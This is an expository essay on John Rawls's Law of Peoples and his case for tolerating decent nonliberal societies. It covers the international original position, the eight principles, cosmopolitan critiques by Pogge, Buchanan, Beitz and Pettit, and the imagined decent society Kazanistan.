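# Rawls's Law of Peoples and the toleration of decent nonliberal societies

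## Rawls's theory of justice and the question of liberal foreign policy

The Law of Peoples is a theory of how societies ought to treat one another. The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) set out its final version in his book *The Law of Peoples* (1999). The theory's most disputed claim is that liberal democracies should tolerate some nonliberal societies as equal members of international society, provided that they keep the peace, consult their members and honor a short list of urgent human rights. Rawls called such societies decent. He reached this claim by extending, in steps, a theory he had first built for a single democratic society.

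### Justice within one society

Rawls presented his theory of justice within a single society, which he named justice as fairness, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Its subject is what he called the basic structure, which is a society's constitution, legal system, economy and family taken together. These institutions largely settle which rights people have, what work they can get and how much they earn. Most people cannot realistically leave the society they grew up in, so staying does not show that they consent. The basic structure therefore needs a justification that each of them could accept. To keep the problem manageable, Rawls first assumed a closed society, which has no relations with other countries and which people enter only by birth and leave only by death.

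If real citizens met to settle the terms of their society, those who could threaten the others, or hold out longest, would get the better bargain. Rawls removes that advantage with the original position, a thought experiment in which each citizen has a representative and the representatives must agree, once and for all, on principles for society's basic structure. They choose behind a veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that a representative does not know the race, gender, age, wealth, talents or religion of the citizen she speaks for, nor how developed the society's economy is. She does know the general findings of economics and psychology, that resources are moderately scarce, and that citizens differ in religion and in their plans of life. She also knows that every citizen wants more of the all-purpose goods Rawls called primary goods: basic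 rights and liberties, free choice of occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. Since she cannot tailor the principles to her own citizen, she has to look for ones she could accept whoever that citizen turns out to be.

The veil of ignorance rests on the moral idea that nobody deserves to be born rich, gifted or male, so these facts give institutions no reason to favor anyone.

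Rawls argued that the representatives would choose two principles. The first gives every citizen the same full set of basic liberties, including liberty of conscience, free speech and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions: positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society, which Rawls called the difference principle. The first principle has priority over the second, so a government may not restrict anyone's basic liberties for the sake of economic growth.

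An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how demanding the difference principle is. Suppose one economy gives the poorest, middle and richest groups average incomes of 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000, and another gives them 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. Two of the three groups earn more in the second economy, and if the groups are equal in size, its average income is more than twice that of the first. The difference principle still requires the first, because its poorest group earns more. It also requires the first economy over one in which everybody gets 10,000, so equal shares are only the starting point for comparison.

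The main alternative to Rawls's principles was utilitarianism, understood here as the rule that institutions should produce the highest average well-being. Under this rule, a majority might restrict the religion of a weak minority whenever the majority gained enough from it. Rawls argued that a representative who does not know whether her citizen belongs to that minority will not risk this when she can secure equal liberty for certain. His separate argument for the difference principle depends on reciprocity. Under that principle, the better-off may gain so long as the worst-off gain too, whereas a rule that maximizes the average above a guaranteed minimum gives those at the minimum reason to suspect that others have prospered at their expense.

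### Reasonable pluralism and *Political Liberalism*

Rawls came to think that this account rested on an unrealistic picture of citizens. In the just society of *A Theory of Justice*, they all affirm the same liberal moral outlook. But people who are free to think, worship and associate as they choose adopt different comprehensive doctrines, Rawls's term for religious, philosophical or moral views that cover much or all of what is valuable in life. Some of this disagreement comes from prejudice or bad reasoning, but much of it arises because the questions are hard and conscientious people bring different experiences to them. Rawls called lasting disagreement of this second kind reasonable pluralism. He thought that only the oppressive use of state power could unite a society around one comprehensive doctrine, even a liberal one such as Kant's or Mill's.

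Any liberal theory faces the difficulty that citizens disagree about the deepest questions yet must live under one body of law, which the state enforces on all of them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls answered that a society's basic law should follow a political conception of justice, one that does not depend on any comprehensive doctrine. He built this conception from ideas he took to be already present in the public life of a democracy, namely that citizens are free and equal and should cooperate on terms fair to each of them. Several conceptions fit this description, and all of them protect the familiar basic liberties, give those liberties special priority and assure citizens the means to use them. Justice as fairness became the most egalitarian member of this family, and Rawls later started from the whole family when he turned to international questions.

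A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist live in a town whose council proposes to refuse building permits to every congregation except the largest. All three object, appealing to the right of religious freedom. The Catholic can cite the Second Vatican Council, which in 1965 based that right on the dignity of the human person. The Muslim may believe that God does not value forced worship, and the atheist that people should decide religious questions for themselves. They disagree about God but want the same law, each for reasons drawn from their own view of life. Rawls said that citizens have an overlapping consensus when they support a whole political conception in this way.

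He contrasted it with a modus vivendi, a peace that lasts only while the balance of power supports it. The history of the Catholic position illustrates the difference. Rawls quotes the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, who said that the council had cleared up an old ambiguity: the Church does not follow a double standard, asking for freedom where Catholics are few and for privilege where they are many. A citizen who followed such a standard would stop supporting religious freedom once her side was in the majority, while a citizen who supports it from conviction would have no such reason to change her mind.

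### How far to tolerate nonliberal societies

Societies differ from one another at least as much as the citizens of one society do, and many do not treat their members as free and equal in the liberal sense. Rawls therefore asked how far a reasonably just liberal people should tolerate nonliberal ones. He uses "people" to mean a society with a common government, common sympathies and a moral nature. Toleration, as he uses the term internationally, means refraining from political, economic and military sanctions against a society and also recognizing it as an equal member in good standing.

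Rawls first discussed the question of liberal foreign policy at length in a 1993 lecture, *The Law of Peoples*, which shares its title with his later book. He held that tyrannies cannot be members in good standing of a reasonable society of peoples. But he thought that requiring every society to be liberal would go against liberalism's own principle of toleration. He argued that a liberal society must respect a society organized around a religion, so long as its institutions meet certain conditions, just as a liberal citizen respects her neighbor's religion so long as the neighbor practices it within just terms. Much of the later dispute concerns whether a society is enough like a citizen for this comparison to work.

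Rawls gave the lecture on February 12, 1993, in the Oxford Amnesty series. Before then, he had discussed international justice only briefly, in a section of *A Theory of Justice* on the aims and limits of just war. He was never satisfied with the lecture or the published essay. He later wrote that he had tried to cover too much and had left himself open to misinterpretation. He returned to the subject in three seminars at Princeton in April 1995, rewrote them during 1997 and 1998, and published the result as the 1999 book. The lecture's "well-ordered hierarchical society" became the book's "decent hierarchical people", and the seven principles for relations between peoples became eight when Rawls added a duty to assist societies living under unfavorable conditions.

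Rawls kept the same method, taking up subjects in sequence and looking for principles suited to each, whereas a utilitarian applies one principle to individuals, constitutions and international relations alike. He argued that families and constitutional democracies need different principles because of their different structures and purposes, not their different sizes. For the same reason, he did not assume that his two principles of justice would fit the world as a whole. Instead, he used the original position a second time, with representatives of peoples as the parties. He thought some extension of this sort was necessary because, without it, a liberal conception of justice would seem to apply only to societies that were already liberal.

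In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls works out principles for the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal people. He considers the point of view of decent peoples, he wrote, "not to prescribe principles of justice for them" but to make sure that a liberal people's foreign policy is reasonable from their side as well. A liberal people may therefore have a duty to tolerate a society that is unjust by liberal standards. Rawls conceded that a world of liberal and decent peoples would not be fully just by liberal principles, and he said he believed liberal democracy superior to other forms of society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) likewise reads him as holding that democratic peoples may not use political power or pressure to change decent societies, but that these societies are still open to moral criticism. To refute him, a critic has to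 show both that decent societies treat some of their members unjustly and that this injustice is a good enough reason to deny them equal standing.

### Ideal theory, nonideal theory and five types of society

Rawls divided his theory into an ideal and a nonideal part. Ideal theory assumes that everyone is generally willing to comply with the principles and that conditions are favorable enough for them to do so. Nonideal theory drops these assumptions. Part of it deals with regimes that refuse to comply, and part with societies that cannot because of poverty or their history. Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought nonideal theory would otherwise have no aim, since it concerns how to get from the present world to the ideal one by steps that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

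He sorted societies into five types and called the first two, liberal and decent peoples, well-ordered.

| Type of society | What marks it | Place in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | A reasonably just constitutional democracy | Ideal theory; members in good standing |
| Decent peoples | Not liberal, but peaceful, respectful of human rights and governed in consultation with their members | Ideal theory; members in good standing |
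| Outlaw states | Refusal to comply with the Law of Peoples, through aggression or grave violations of human rights | Nonideal theory; other societies may defend themselves, apply pressure and in grave cases intervene |
| Burdened societies | Historical, social or economic circumstances that make a liberal or decent regime difficult or impossible to achieve | Nonideal theory; well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist them |
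| Benevolent absolutisms | Respect for most human rights, but no meaningful part for members in political decisions | Not well-ordered; they keep the right of self-defense |

A society's type depends on its conduct as well as its constitution. A liberal democracy that goes to war for wealth or empire becomes an outlaw state, and so does a state that leaves its neighbors alone but violates the human rights of a minority at home. Benevolent absolutism is the least developed category. Rawls writes in one place that these societies honor human rights and in another that they honor most of them, and they fit neither branch of his nonideal theory. He described only one kind of decent people, using an invented Muslim country named Kazanistan as his example, but he left room for other kinds.

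Rawls placed decent peoples in ideal theory, and this matters more than any of these details. He held that the aim of the Law of Peoples would be fully achieved once every society had either a liberal or a decent regime, so decent societies belong to the best world his theory describes. He hoped that they would become more liberal over time, of their own accord, but he did not defend tolerating them as a mere concession to circumstances until they change.

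### Disappointed allies

In this debate, cosmopolitanism is the view that individuals, not societies, are the ultimate units of concern in global justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) adds that each person's interests deserve equal consideration whatever her nationality. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge had used Rawls's own reasoning to defend cosmopolitan conclusions. They argued that nobody deserves to be born into a rich country any more than into a rich family, so the difference principle should apply to the whole world. Rawls thanked both men in his preface for their comments on drafts, but he had representatives of peoples choose the principles, left out the difference principle and admitted nonliberal societies as equals.

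Other critics accused the later work of contradicting nearly everything that had made the earlier work important. Wenar (2004), in *The Unity of Rawls's Work*, reports this charge and answers it by stressing the parallels between Rawls's domestic and global theories. The book's standing is still disputed. Vergara (2024), in *Twenty-five years on*, acknowledges that many have rejected Rawls's view but argues that the book should remain a foundational text. *Rawls and the Rediscovery of Liberal Hope* (2025) sets aside the dominant reading of the book as a modest and even conservative retreat, and treats it as the work in which Rawls made hope a central liberal virtue.

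## Why the parties are peoples and not persons or states

In Rawls's international original position, each representative speaks for a people rather than a citizen, which leads to much of what disappointed his cosmopolitan readers. Representatives of individual persons would have reason to ask for equal liberties for everyone on earth. Representatives of states, as theorists of war and diplomacy often describe states, would have reason to keep the right to fight for territory and advantage. Rawls thought that peoples, by their nature, would ask for neither.

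### What makes a society a people

Rawls defined a liberal people by its institutions, its culture and its moral character. Its government is a reasonably just constitutional democracy that voters effectively control and that protects their fundamental interests. A government fails this test if its officials pursue their own bureaucratic ambitions, or if wealthy private interests secretly control it. Its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", which make them cooperate more willingly with one another than with outsiders and want to live under the same government. Mill thought that language, religion and descent could all produce this feeling, but that the strongest source was a shared political history, with pride and regret over the same events. A liberal people also holds firmly to a conception of right and justice. It offers other peoples fair terms of cooperation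 and keeps to those terms when it can count on the others to do so. Decent peoples need not have democratic governments, but they are just as willing to offer fair terms.

Rawls conceded that hardly any country would qualify as a people if common sympathies required a single language and shared historical memories, because conquest and migration have mixed the populations of most democracies. He began with the simple case, hoping its principles would later help with harder ones. He also believed that a just liberal or decent government could satisfy the reasonable cultural interests of different ethnic and national groups.

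Rawls avoided the word "state" because, for about three centuries after the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, international law let states go to war to advance their policies and deal with their own populations largely as they pleased. Peoples have neither power. Rawls based his argument about war on the closed society of his domestic theory. Such a society has no neighbors and needs police and courts but no army, so its principles of justice cannot by themselves give its government a right to wage war. That right has to come from principles that peoples accept together, and the same principles limit what a government may do to its own members. Rawls observed that international law had been moving this way since the Second World War, by confining war largely to self-defense and restricting governments in the name of human rights.

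States and peoples also want different things. Many theories of international politics portray states as rivals for power, wealth and prestige. Rawls found an example of this in Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that the weak have always been subject to the strong. A people wants to protect its territory, political independence and free institutions, and the safety and well-being of its citizens, and it limits these aims to what it can reasonably ask others to accept. All peoples can achieve such aims together, whereas two rival states cannot both grow stronger relative to each other. Rawls therefore expected peoples to be satisfied with their position and have no reason to fight one another.

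A people also has a proper pride, which Rawls called *amour-propre*, borrowing Rousseau's term. This self-respect rests on the members' common awareness of the trials in their history and the achievements of their culture, and it leads them to insist that other peoples treat them as equals. States have often sought glory at others' expense, whereas a people seeks equal standing and is ready to grant it to others. Rawls called this readiness crucial to the difference between peoples and states. Because peoples have these traits by definition, a critic may grant that such parties would agree on peaceful terms and still ask whether anything in the world fits the description.

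### The second original position

Rawls first ran the international thought experiment for liberal peoples alone. Each people has already settled its own principles of justice and has one representative, whatever its size. The representatives are equally situated, and each tries to advance her people's fundamental interests as well as she can.

Behind the veil of ignorance, a representative does not know the size of her people's territory or population, their relative strength, their natural resources or their level of economic development. She does know that conditions are good enough for constitutional democracy, since she knows that she speaks for a liberal society. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, points out that because the parties know what kind of regime they represent, Rawls has to repeat the exercise with decent peoples and show that they arrive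 at the same principles.

A representative who knew that her people had a dominant economy might want trade rules that let it form a cartel. Behind the veil of ignorance, she does not know whether her people's economy is large or small, so she and the other representatives prefer standards that keep the market open and competitive.

A liberal people has no comprehensive doctrine as a people, although its citizens and their associations do. Rawls therefore did not need to explain, as he did at length in the domestic case, why the parties should not know the religious and moral doctrines of the citizens they represent. A liberal people's interests come from the political conception of justice it has adopted, so its representative tries to keep the society just, safe and independent. These interests include the well-being of citizens, but she represents the society as a whole rather than each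 citizen separately.

### Eight familiar principles

The domestic parties compare Rawls's two principles with utilitarianism and other rivals. The international parties have no such menu. Rawls gave them eight principles, which he took from the history and practice of international law:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. Peoples must keep their treaties and other undertakings.
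3. Peoples are equal, and they are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. Peoples must not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may go to war in self-defense but for no other reason.
6. Peoples must honor human rights.
7. Peoples must observe certain limits in the way they fight.
8. Peoples must assist other peoples whose unfavorable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

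Rawls called his list of principles for the Law of Peoples incomplete and qualified some of them. For example, the duty not to intervene does not apply when a government gravely violates human rights.

Rawls limited the parties to the eight principles because he thought they would see no reason to propose others. Just as the domestic parties start from equal shares of goods, the international parties start from equal rights and independence, which every representative wants to preserve for her own society. How to interpret the principles remains open.

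When the peoples' representatives debate the fifth principle, they limit the right to war to self-defense, including collective defense. For centuries European states claimed a right to go to war for religion, dynasty, territory or glory, but satisfied peoples don't need that right and have much to fear from it. The word "independence" in the first principle also needs interpretation, because a government might take it to include the freedom to abuse its own population. Liberal peoples read it more narrowly because they care about human rights.

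The parties can also agree on common institutions. Rawls imagined an organization to keep trade fair, a cooperative bank from which peoples could borrow, and a Confederation of Peoples with a role like the United Nations'. Larger peoples would pay larger dues to the Confederation. He ruled out a world government because he agreed with Kant that it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife.

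Pogge objects to the form of this agreement. In the domestic case, the parties choose a standard of justice that citizens later use to redesign their institutions as circumstances change. In the international case, the parties adopt rules directly, so peoples may be stuck with rules that no longer serve them. Pogge grants that fixed rules may reduce mistaken and corrupt judgments, but he asks why this should settle the matter between peoples and not within them. Rawls can reply that the parties may always reopen the interpretation of the eight principles. This gives peoples some room to adapt, but they still lack a standard for judging the world's economic institutions as a whole.

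### Why the parties reject the principle of utility

Rawls considered one rival, the principle of utility, and argued that peoples would reject both its classical form, which maximizes total well-being, and its average form.

Suppose a large people of 50 million and a small people of 5 million share a river. A dam would raise well-being by 2 units for each member of the large people, a gain of 100 million, and lower it by 10 units for each member of the small people, a loss of 50 million. Total well-being would rise by 50 million and average well-being by about 0.9 units per person, so both forms of the principle favor the dam. The small people would have to bear the loss even if it never consented and got nothing in return.

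Rawls objects that no people with its own government is prepared to accept, as a first principle, that benefits to another people outweigh hardships to itself. The qualification "as a first principle" matters because a people may still accept a particular loss in a treaty, and the eighth principle requires it to take on burdens for others.

Behind the veil of ignorance, a representative does not know whether her people would gain or lose from the dam. If she assumes an even chance of speaking for either people, the average member she represents has an even chance of gaining 2 units or losing 10. She expects a loss of 4 units and refuses. If the parties represented persons instead, each person would have ten chances in eleven of belonging to the large people. His representative would expect a gain of about 0.9 units and, if she cared only about the expected outcome, would accept. Rawls did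 not argue from probabilities in this way, and a people's representative who did would also accept if the gain on one side were large enough. But the choice of parties changes the result here because equality between peoples gives the 5 million, taken together, the same weight as the 50 million.

In *Rawls's political ontology*, Pettit (2005) traces Rawls's domestic objection to utilitarianism to a view of what a society is. One person can sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because both fall within a single life. Utilitarians, as Rawls read them, extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. Two peoples on a river are not one person either, so a gain on one bank does not cancel a loss on the other. A cosmopolitan can agree and add that the 5 million who lose are separate persons too. She can reject the dam for their sake without giving peoples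 any standing of their own, so the failure of utilitarianism does not settle who the parties should be.

### Whether borders contain peoples

Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, doubts that "a people" is a clear enough category for such a central role. In many parts of the world, official borders do not match ethnicity, language, culture or history, and groups share these things to varying degrees. In the 2004 article Pogge separates two sources of vagueness. It is unclear which groups count as peoples, since groups such as the Kurds, the Maori and the Sami often straddle state borders or live within a larger nation. It is also unclear who belongs to a given people, since passport, culture, descent and choice give different answers and some persons seem to belong to several peoples. Pogge would rather spread the powers of sovereignty over several levels of government than concentrate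 them in states.

Rawls argued that an asset such as land tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for it and bears the loss from neglecting it. A people, acting through its government, is that agent for its territory, and it is also responsible for the size of its population. It may not make up for its own carelessness by conquering its neighbors or by moving into their land without their consent. This defense of boundaries does not depend on their matching cultures. Rawls granted that boundaries are historically arbitrary, but he thought that critics who dwell on this focus on the wrong thing, since without a world state there must be boundaries of some kind.

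This shows that every territory needs a responsible agent, but not that the agent must be a society with common sympathies or that a single level of government should hold all the responsibility. Under Pogge's scheme, a province might be responsible for its forests and a continental body for its rivers. Pogge adds that a good reason for having borders may not justify all the effects they now have. Being born in Mexico rather than the United States affects a person's prospects far more than being born in Kansas rather than Iowa.

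Pettit offers an account of a people that relies less on culture. He uses the invented word "civicity" for a society whose members argue about what their government should do and thereby build up a stock of considerations that all sides accept as relevant. Two citizens may disagree about a public health system and still agree that it is important to protect the poor from severe deprivation. Such debate seldom settles a policy, but it obliges the government to justify its decisions, or at least its procedures, by these shared considerations. On this account, several nations could form one people as long as their members took part in the same debate.

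*O conceito de povos em Rawls frente aos desafios da irracionalidade social* (Moura 2025) quotes at length a later essay by Pettit. On Pettit's reading of Rawls, a government that fails to respect its citizens usurps the people's place and does not represent a people at all, even badly. This would explain why Rawls kept the word "people" for well-ordered societies and wrote of outlaw *states*. Moura also reports a dilemma that the political theorist Seyla Benhabib posed for Rawls. If peoples are territorial units with governments, they look very much like states, and if he drops the government from the definition, he may have to return to individuals as the basic units. Pettit's account answers the first half of the dilemma, since it distinguishes a people by the control its members have over their government. It helps less where groups disagree about whether to share a government, because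 the kind of debate Pettit describes can begin only after someone has settled who takes part in it.

### Buchanan's vanished world

Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls wrote rules for a world that no longer exists. He calls that world Westphalian, after the 1648 peace treaties associated with an order of self-contained sovereign states. Buchanan finds it plausible to let representatives of peoples choose the principles for relations between states, but he thinks they would choose different principles from Rawls's if they took account of two facts.

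Buchanan argues that there is a global basic structure, a set of international institutions that deeply affects how societies and their members fare. A representative who did not know whether her people was weak or strong would hardly let the strongest set the terms of these institutions. Stoian (2012) reports in *Global or National Justice?* that Buchanan has the parties add three principles: equal opportunity for peoples in international institutions, democratic participation in running them, and a limit on economic inequality. *States Are Not Basic Structures* (2019) departs from Rawls more sharply than Buchanan does, by denying that a state is a basic structure.

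Buchanan's other fact is that the population of a state is often not a people in Rawls's sense, so the parties would also want principles for conflicts between groups within a state. Rawls did hold that no people may secede to subjugate another, and he denied that the American South had a right to secede in 1860–61, because it did so to preserve slavery. He also allowed other societies to condemn a government that limits the rights of its minorities. But the eight principles give no guidance about a minority whose human rights are secure and that still wants to govern itself.

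Stoian accepts that there is a global basic structure but still defends Rawls. He uses the political theorist Laura Valentini's distinction between coercion by an agent, such as a state that punishes lawbreakers, and coercion by a system of rules that foreseeably and avoidably restricts people's freedom. Within a modern society, someone has to enforce the rules because individuals could not otherwise rely on one another to cooperate. Stoian argues that just states can cooperate without coercion. He concludes that the remedy for an unfair international system is to make it less coercive. The equality of peoples would do this, and no further principles of distribution are necessary. He adds that small states already have a voice, since every country has an equal vote in the United Nations General Assembly.

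This last point is weak, because most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding and Stoian himself notes that the United States can block decisions of the International Monetary Fund. His main argument is better, but it concerns a reformed world in which a poor people can refuse the terms that others offer. It does not show that the eight principles are a good guide to the present world, and it does not address Buchanan's point about conflicts inside states.

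### Societies as moral agents

Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, locates the main theoretical difference between Rawls and the cosmopolitans in how they view the moral status of societies. Rawls tends to regard each society as a moral agent with its own interests and collective responsibility for its past actions. Cosmopolitans value a society's independence because of what it does for persons, and they would give no weight to an interest that belonged to the society but to none of its members.

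Pogge turns the objection into a charge of inconsistency. Within a society, Rawls gives a church or a club no weight of its own and considers it only so far as individuals choose it and identify with it, but between societies he bases the choice of principles on the interests of peoples and gives individuals' interests no separate weight. Rawls cannot explain this by the need to accommodate decent societies, because on his own account they too are committed to the good of their members. Pogge asks why the representatives of liberal and decent peoples do not give at least some weight to the individual interests that both recognize.

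Pettit's work bears on the first half of Beitz's description, the idea that a society can act and be responsible. A group that acts as one agent needs a single consistent set of judgments, and majority voting may not produce one. Suppose that two of three committee members think a bridge is necessary, and two think it is affordable, but only one thinks it is both. A committee that acts on the two majority judgments must treat the bridge as both necessary and affordable, which most of its members deny. Pettit holds that modern peoples are too large and loosely knit to form such a set of judgments, so the citizens by themselves are not a single agent. Moura reports that in his later essay Pettit attributes agency to the people *as represented in government*. A people represented in this way pursues certain ends, follows judgments that its members authorize, and is at least minimally rational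 in doing so.

This explains how a people can sign a treaty and answer for breaking it a generation later. It does not show that a people's interests should count separately from those of its members. A company can also sign contracts and answer for breaking them, but Rawls's domestic theory gives companies no representative in the original position.

### One original position for everyone

The most direct alternative is a single global original position. David Richards, Thomas Scanlon, Brian Barry, Beitz and Pogge have considered versions of it. In it, every person in the world has a representative, and the veil hides nationality along with wealth, talent and religion. The parties choose principles for the world's institutions and decide questions such as whether there should be separate states. Following the reasoning of *A Theory of Justice*, they would begin by giving all persons the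 same basic rights and liberties. According to Stoian, Pogge argued in *Realizing Rawls* (1989) that parties who had first chosen principles for their own societies would regret the choice once they learned that those societies belonged to a global system.

Rawls replied that using a global original position assumes what it should prove. If all persons must have the liberal rights of citizens in a constitutional democracy, then only liberal societies are acceptable, and a liberal people's foreign policy will be to gradually make all the others liberal. The mere possibility of a global original position does not show that this is right. Rawls preferred to start from the existing world of many peoples and ask whether a liberal people could accept some nonliberal ones as equals.

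Rawls's reply works against anyone who treats the global thought experiment as a proof, but it also applies to his own thought experiment. An original position in which the parties represent peoples assumes from the start that peoples deserve equal standing. A cosmopolitan also need not conclude that every society must be liberal. Pogge agrees with Rawls that a just world could contain nonliberal societies so long as they secure human rights, and he thinks his own concern with international inequality can be met even if the parties represent peoples.

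Rawls's defenders therefore need a positive reason for starting with peoples, and some find it in democratic self-government. *The Law of Nations*, a commentary on Rawls, stresses that his principles of justice always concerned what members of one society owe one another, not what societies owe outsiders. Nili (2010), in *A Poggean passport for fairness?*, connects this restriction with Rousseau. He reads *A Theory of Justice* as a theory for citizens who rule themselves as a sovereign body, whereas Pogge reads it as mainly about how institutions distribute goods among individuals. On Nili's reading, the international parties can consistently represent peoples and protect their independence, because justice at home was meant to create a self-governing people.

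Pettit reaches a similar result using an example from Robert Nozick, a libertarian critic of Rawls, in which castaways living alone on separate islands learn about one another. Nozick thought that they had the same basic claims on one another as members of a society do. Rawls had to deny this, because he held that social cooperation creates claims of justice that strangers do not have. Pettit concludes that rules of international justice must deal with peoples first, and with individuals only through their peoples.

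Unlike the castaways in the example, people in different countries today trade with one another under common rules of commerce and finance. If Buchanan is right about the global basic structure, this cooperation could create claims of justice between them, but trade alone does not create such claims if they depend on governing together, as Nili and Pettit suggest. Even Nili, who defends the coherence of Rawls's two theories, thinks that *The Law of Peoples* fails as a guide to the actual world.

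Self-government is also hard to use as a reason for admitting decent peoples, because their members do not rule themselves as equal citizens. Pettit treats these peoples as closed civicities. A widely shared idea of the common good guides their governments, but not everyone is free to speak, and some members do not accept the religious or moral doctrine that the society gives priority to.

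## What makes a nonliberal society decent

Rawls argues that liberal peoples should treat a decent society as an equal even if it is not democratic. A decent society must meet two criteria, one for its conduct abroad and one for its system of law. Liberal democracies meet both, but a society can meet them without being liberal.

### The two criteria

The first criterion is that the society has no aggressive aims and recognizes that it must pursue its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. Its religion or philosophy may shape its government, and it may seek influence abroad, for example by sending missionaries, but it must respect the independence of other societies and the religious and civil liberties within them. Rawls contrasted such a society with the leading European states during the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

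The second criterion concerns the legal system and has three parts:

- The law secures human rights for all members of the people. Rawls's short list includes freedom from slavery and a measure of religious freedom.
- The law imposes genuine moral duties and obligations on everyone in the territory, which members can recognize as more than commands backed by force.
- Judges and other officials have a "sincere and not unreasonable belief" that a common good idea of justice guides the law.

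A common good idea of justice takes into account what the society sees as the fundamental interests of everyone in it. Rawls distinguished it from a common aim, which is something the society as a whole tries to achieve, such as spreading its religion. A decent society may pursue a common aim only within the limits set by its duty to consult its members and protect their rights.

Rawls adapted much of this from the legal philosopher Philip Soper, who argued in *A Theory of Law* (1984) that a legal system, unlike a scheme of enforced commands, must give rise to moral duties. A slave may obey her owner out of fear, but the arrangement gives her no reason to think she ought to. A judge in a slave society fails Rawls's test even if he sincerely believes that its laws serve everyone, because nobody can reasonably believe this while the law systematically violates some people's human rights. Officials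 must also show their good faith by defending the law in public, which they can do in the courts.

The two criteria also explain why Rawls expected decent peoples to accept the same eight principles as liberal peoples. A people with no aggressive aims can accept equal standing in the second original position as fair. A government guided by a common good idea of justice will want its representative to protect the society's independence and its members' human rights.

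### Decent but not fully reasonable

Rawls listed and explained the criteria rather than deriving them from a definition of decency, and he left readers to judge whether a society that meets them deserves equal standing. He guessed that most, though not all, reasonable citizens of a liberal society would think it does.

Rawls regarded decency as a weaker idea of the same kind as reasonableness. Reasonable citizens offer one another fair terms of cooperation as equals. A decent society regards its members as responsible people who can tell right from wrong and do their part, but it need not give them the equal basic rights of citizens.

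In Rawls's account, a decent society must allow some liberty of conscience but need not allow the same amount for everyone. He called traditional doctrines that take this position "not fully unreasonable", placing them between fully reasonable doctrines, which accept full and equal liberty of conscience, and fully unreasonable ones, which deny it entirely. A decent society may therefore have a state religion with privileges and with authority over some government policy, but it may not persecute any other religion or deny its followers the conditions for practicing it in peace and without fear.

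Because religious freedom may be unequal in a decent society, Rawls thought it essential that the society allow its members to emigrate and help them do so. He considered the objection that a right to leave is pointless unless some other country must let the emigrant in. He replied that many rights, including the right to marry, depend on another party's cooperation. This shows that the right to emigrate is a real right, but it still does little for a believer whom no country will admit. The right also does not show that those who stay accept their unequal position, since few people can realistically leave.

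### The consultation hierarchy

In public life, a decent hierarchical people treats its members as belonging to groups, such as associations, corporations and estates. A body represents each group in what Rawls called a consultation hierarchy. Such a society might argue, as Hegel did, that citizens who vote as individuals tend to think mainly of their private economic concerns, whereas those who vote as members of a group consider the broader interests of political life.

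Rawls gave six guidelines for consultation:

1. The government must consult all groups.
2. Each member of the people must belong to a group.
3. The body representing a group must include at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers, who make the final decision, must weigh the views of every body they consult, and officials must explain and justify the decision when called upon.
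5. The decision should follow the society's special priorities.
6. These priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the society should state the fair terms of that cooperation explicitly.

The six guidelines do not specify how representatives are chosen, although Rawls mentions "elected bodies" when he later sums up the idea of decency.

Members have a right to express political dissent at some point in the procedure, often when their group selects its representatives. The government must take this dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Officials may not refuse to listen on the ground that the dissenters are incompetent, because that would make the regime paternalistic. Dissenters who remain dissatisfied may protest again if they explain why, and the government must then give them a fuller reply. But their dissent must stay within the basic framework of the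 society's common good idea of justice. A group that rejected this framework altogether, for example by demanding a secular state, might have no right to a hearing.

### Kazanistan

Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined Muslim society, does not separate religion from the state, and only Muslims may hold its higher political and judicial offices. Members of other religions may worship without fear and keep most other civic rights, and the country encourages them to have a flourishing cultural life of their own. Some of these minorities originated in conquests long ago, and others in immigration that the people permitted.

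The rulers of Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent Muslim society, believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country where they were born and will be, unless it treats them unfairly. To strengthen this loyalty, they let non-Muslims serve in the armed forces and rise to the higher ranks of command. These minorities have supported the government in times of danger.

Kazanistan's rulers have not sought an empire, partly because its theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty. Rawls gave the rulers a view of other religions like one found in Islam some centuries ago, that God wills the differences between religions and only God may punish wrong belief. He added that the Ottoman Empire had tolerated Jews and Christians and had even invited them to Constantinople.

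Rawls called Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim society, decent but not perfectly just. It would allow a Christian to command troops in wartime but not to sit on its highest court.

### A complaint and its answer

Suppose a law in Kazanistan lets a husband forbid his wife to take paid work. Members of a women's association object to the law when they choose their representatives, who take the objection to an assembly where the government must reply. A minister answers that the law protects family life, one of the country's special priorities. The representatives are not satisfied. They say that some husbands earn too little to feed their children, and that a law that keeps these families hungry cannot serve everyone's fundamental interests. The minister must address this point and may not just repeat his first answer. If the judges agree that the law conflicts with the country's own idea of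 the common good, the government may change it. Rawls imagined that dissent had already led, in much this way, to important reforms in the rights and role of Kazanistan's women.

The rulers may also weigh the objection, explain their reasons and keep the law. The women can then protest again, but they cannot vote the rulers out.

In a democratic election, women could help remove the government without having to justify their votes. But an election does not guarantee them a reply to their complaint, and a party that can win without their support may ignore it. Consultation gives even a small group a right to a reply, though the rulers still make the decision.

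A petition gives the women less than either, because a ruler may leave it unanswered or grant it as a favor. Consultation can also turn into something like petition. Rawls noted that the purpose of consultation in Islamic political institutions was often to secure the subjects' loyalty to the caliph or to let him discover how strong the opposition was. The government's duty to answer objections on their merits makes consultation decent.

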